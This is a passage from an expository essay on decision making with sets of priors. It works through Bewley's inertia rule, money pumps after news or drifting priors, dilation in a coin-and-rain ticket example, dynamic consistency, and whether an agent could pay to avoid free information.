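A report may then arrive, with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.025 in state 2. Because the report is 36 times as likely in state 1, it multiplies the odds of state 1 by 36. Odds of 1 to 9 (p = 0.1) become 4 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 (p = 0.2) become 9 to 1, so the agent's range for p is now 0.8 to 0.9. If the trader offers A- = (15, 7), the expected gain is 16p − 9, which is at least 3.8 across this range, so the agent accepts again.

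The agent now holds something worth one unit less in each state than what it started with. But when it gave up A, it did not know the report would arrive. If no report arrives, p falls to 0.025 or less and the agent keeps B.

| State | Report arrives | Final holding | Change compared with keeping A | Probability if p = 0.1 | Probability if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | A- | −1 | 0.0900 | 0.18 |
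| 1 | No | B | −8 | 0.0100 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Yes | A- | −1 | 0.0225 | 0.02 |
| 2 | No | B | +8 | 0.8775 | 0.78 |

The strategy's expected gain over keeping A is about 6.83 at p = 0.1 and 5.88 at p = 0.2. The gain is linear in p, so it is positive under every initial prior.

The general proof uses the *law of total expectation*, by which an overall expected value is the average of the expected values given each possible piece of news, weighted by the probability of that news. Let h stand for everything the agent has observed when it receives an offer, and let D_h be the change it then makes to its holding, or zero if it refuses. Under any initial prior π, the expected change from start to finish is

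the sum over all h of π(h) × E_π(D_h | h).

Every accepted trade contributes a positive term and every refusal contributes zero. If the agent would accept a trade after at least one possible history, its strategy is better than keeping its first holding under every initial prior. So, provided trading eventually stops, the strategy must yield at least as much as the first holding in at least one case, however many reports and offers there are. The history h has to include the offers themselves, because a trader may choose what to offer using information the agent lacks. The offer is then also news, and the agent must condition on it.

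Thornley's policy is to never settle for something worse than an option one has turned down. Taken literally, it would forbid the second trade, because A- is worse than A, which the agent gave up. The agent would then be stuck with B, which is worth between 3.8 and 5.4 less than A- after the report. When news can arrive, a rule that depends on past options has to compare whole strategies, not just holdings.

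### Priors that change without evidence

Suppose no report is possible, but the agent's range for p is 0.1 to 0.2 at the first offer and 0.8 to 0.9 at the second. It makes the same two trades and ends with A-, one unit worse off in both states than when it started. A trader who could foresee the change could instead charge almost 4.8 for each swap, first from A to B and then back to A. If the agent's priors kept swinging back and forth, the trader could repeat this indefinitely.

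Evidence could not have been certain to cause this change. By the law of total expectation, the initial probability of state 1 is the average of its possible updated values. A prior that starts at 0.2 therefore has at most a 2 in 9 chance of rising to 0.9, and one that starts at 0.1 has at most a 1 in 8 chance of rising to 0.8.

If one prior stays in the agent's set at every offer, each accepted trade raises expected utility under that prior, so the trades can't add up to a certain loss, even if the set changes without evidence. Narrowing is therefore safe in this respect, although Elga rejected it because it changes beliefs without evidence. Overlap between each set and the next is not enough. An agent whose range drifts from 0.1–0.4 to 0.3–0.7 and then to 0.6–0.9 would swap A for B at the start and B for A- at the end.

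This leaves a gap in the surprise version of inertia. Bewley gives each surprise problem its own set of priors and does not say how that set relates to the old one. The agent can't get the new priors by conditioning the old ones, because it had given the surprising event probability zero. His argument that inertia prevents intransitive choices among surprise offers therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the surprise leaves the agent's priors about the payoffs unchanged. That seems reasonable if the surprise is only that someone offers a bet, but less so if it is a collapse in house prices, which would give the agent reason to rethink much else.

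### News that makes the agent less sure

Updating prior by prior can also widen the agent's range of probabilities. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and the agent puts the probability r of rain in a distant city anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The coin and the rain are independent. A ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads and it rains, or if the coin lands tails and it stays dry.

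Before the toss, the probability that the ticket pays is 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r), which is 0.5 whatever r is. Buying has an expected gain of 0.1 under every prior, so the agent buys. If the offer comes after the coin has landed heads, the ticket pays only if it rains, so the expected gain ranges from −0.3 to +0.5 across the priors and the agent refuses. After tails, the ticket pays only if it stays dry, and the agent refuses for the same reason.

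| Time of offer | Probability that the ticket pays | Agent buys below | Agent sells above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After heads | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| After tails | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An agent that bought the ticket before the toss would not sell it back for 0.4 afterwards, but an agent with the same priors that received the offer after the toss would never own the ticket. The order of swap offers matters only when at least two of them compete. Here a single offer is enough, because whether the agent ends up with the ticket depends on whether the offer comes before or after the toss.

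*Dilation* occurs when the agent's range of probabilities for an event widens to contain the earlier range, whatever the news turns out to be. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) explains that this is troubling because the agent learns something, yet seems certain to end up knowing less.

The coin is independent of the rain, but not of whether the ticket pays. Heads makes the ticket more likely to pay if r is 0.9 and less likely if r is 0.1, and the agent does not know which value is right. Strict dilation always requires this kind of disagreement, with a given result making the event more likely under some priors and less likely under others. Because Bewley's set is convex, it must then also contain a prior under which the result is irrelevant, here r = 0.5. Wasserman and Seidenfeld characterised the sets of priors prone to dilation in 1993 and reviewed the subject in *The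 dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994).

Robust Bayesian statistics uses sets of priors to check how much conclusions depend on any one prior. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain models from this field, dilation still appears even as the amount of data grows without limit.

*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study other ways of updating, including some that can narrow the range whatever the agent learns. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* argues that this narrowing, called *contraction*, is as unsettling as dilation, since the agent seems to gain knowledge from nowhere. Updating prior by prior can't cause contraction if there are finitely many possible results. Under the prior that gives an event its highest probability, the event's updated probabilities average to that same probability, so at least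 one result must leave the event at least as likely as before.

Some alternative rules would not help with the coin anyway. For example, an agent could first discard the priors that gave the news a low probability and then condition the rest. But every prior gave heads a probability of 0.5, so the agent would discard none.

Dilation does not expose an agent that follows the inertia rule to a certain loss, because its selling price rises as its buying price falls. A Gilboa–Schmeidler agent with a sure starting position, however, can face a certain loss. Before the toss, the ticket's lowest expected value is 0.5, so the agent buys it for 0.4. After the toss, the lowest expected value is 0.1, so the agent will sell it for 0.2. It loses 0.2 whichever way the coin lands, unless it foresees the second offer and declines the first. An agent that follows the permissive rule makes the same two trades.

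### Consistency before and after the news

An agent's preferences are *dynamically consistent* if it prefers X to Y after learning E exactly when, beforehand, it prefers getting X if E occurs and Y otherwise to getting Y in every case. Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, prove that unanimity preferences have this property if and only if the agent updates prior by prior. The proof uses the same calculation that links Bewley's conditional and overall preferences. They trace the idea to Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* (1987), and note that economists had since treated the result as a kind of folk theorem.

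*Revealed ambiguity and its consequences* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2008) obtains a similar result for a wider class of preferences. According to Faro and Lefort, the paper requires dynamic consistency only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect, and also assumes that an agent ignores states it knows to be impossible. Faro and Lefort derive that assumption from dynamic consistency.

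Dynamic consistency combines two requirements. First, if the agent preferred a switch in advance, it should still prefer that switch when the time comes. Second, if the agent prefers a switch after the news, that switch should already have been worth planning. Ghirardato called this second requirement "information is valuable", and the proof that updating does not create a money pump depends on it.

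Faro and Lefort's agent has two rankings based on the same set of priors. It uses unanimity for judgements it could defend to anyone, and the worst-case rule when it has to choose without such a judgement. Faro and Lefort require dynamic consistency only of the unanimity ranking, because the worst-case rule generally violates it. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the worst-case rule is dynamically consistent if the set of priors is *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of the updated probabilities it allows after different results.

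A rectangular set would also remove the effect of timing in the coin example. It would have to contain a prior that makes rain 10 per cent likely after heads and 90 per cent likely after tails. Under that prior the ticket has a 10 per cent chance of paying even before the toss, so the agent would refuse it at 0.4 at any time. But the agent would have to give up its knowledge that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. Faro and Lefort report that rectangularity also fails in Ellsberg's three-colour urn experiment.

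If the set is not rectangular, timing can matter even though unanimity preferences are dynamically consistent, because dynamic consistency only covers switching plans in one event at a time. Before the toss, buying the ticket only after heads has an expected gain of 0.5(r − 0.4), which ranges from −0.15 to +0.25, so the agent does not prefer it to never buying. The same is true of buying only after tails. The agent does prefer buying in both cases to never buying, for the same reason that it can accept a package of two bets after refusing each bet separately.

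### Whether to avoid free information

Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good showed that an agent with one prior never expects to lose by acquiring free information before a decision, because it can ignore what it learns and will change its choice only when it expects to gain. Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that dilation conflicts with this result.

Suppose the agent knows that someone will offer it the ticket at 0.4 and can decide what to look at before it answers. In this case, the expected gains happen to be the same under every prior.

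| What the agent sees first | Response to the offer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Buys | 0.1 |
| The coin | Refuses | 0 |
| The weather | Buys | 0.1 |
| Both | Buys if the ticket will pay | 0.3 |

The agent would give up anything under 0.1 to avoid seeing the coin, and anything under 0.2 to see both the coin and the weather instead of neither, so information is not generally bad for it. In the earlier example, the report and the offer that followed were together worth at least 0.43 more to the agent than keeping B, under every prior. By the law of total expectation, news can never make trading by the inertia rule worse on average than keeping the current holding. News can only harm the agent by making it refuse trades that it would otherwise have accepted.

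Elga counted paying to avoid relevant information as a drawback of the worst-case rule, and the table shows that the inertia rule shares it if the agent decides only after the toss. An agent that chooses a plan before the toss avoids this problem, because it can plan to buy the ticket however the coin lands, which is better under every prior than never buying. Bewley (1987) shows that an agent may not need detailed contingent planning to reach an undominated plan, and here it only needs to resolve to buy the ticket.

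As with Elga's two bets, inertia then helps the agent carry out the plan. Abandoning the plan after heads would change its expected payoff by between −0.5 and +0.3, so it buys. If the offer instead comes as a surprise after the toss, the agent has no plan to buy, and the same range of probabilities leads it to refuse.
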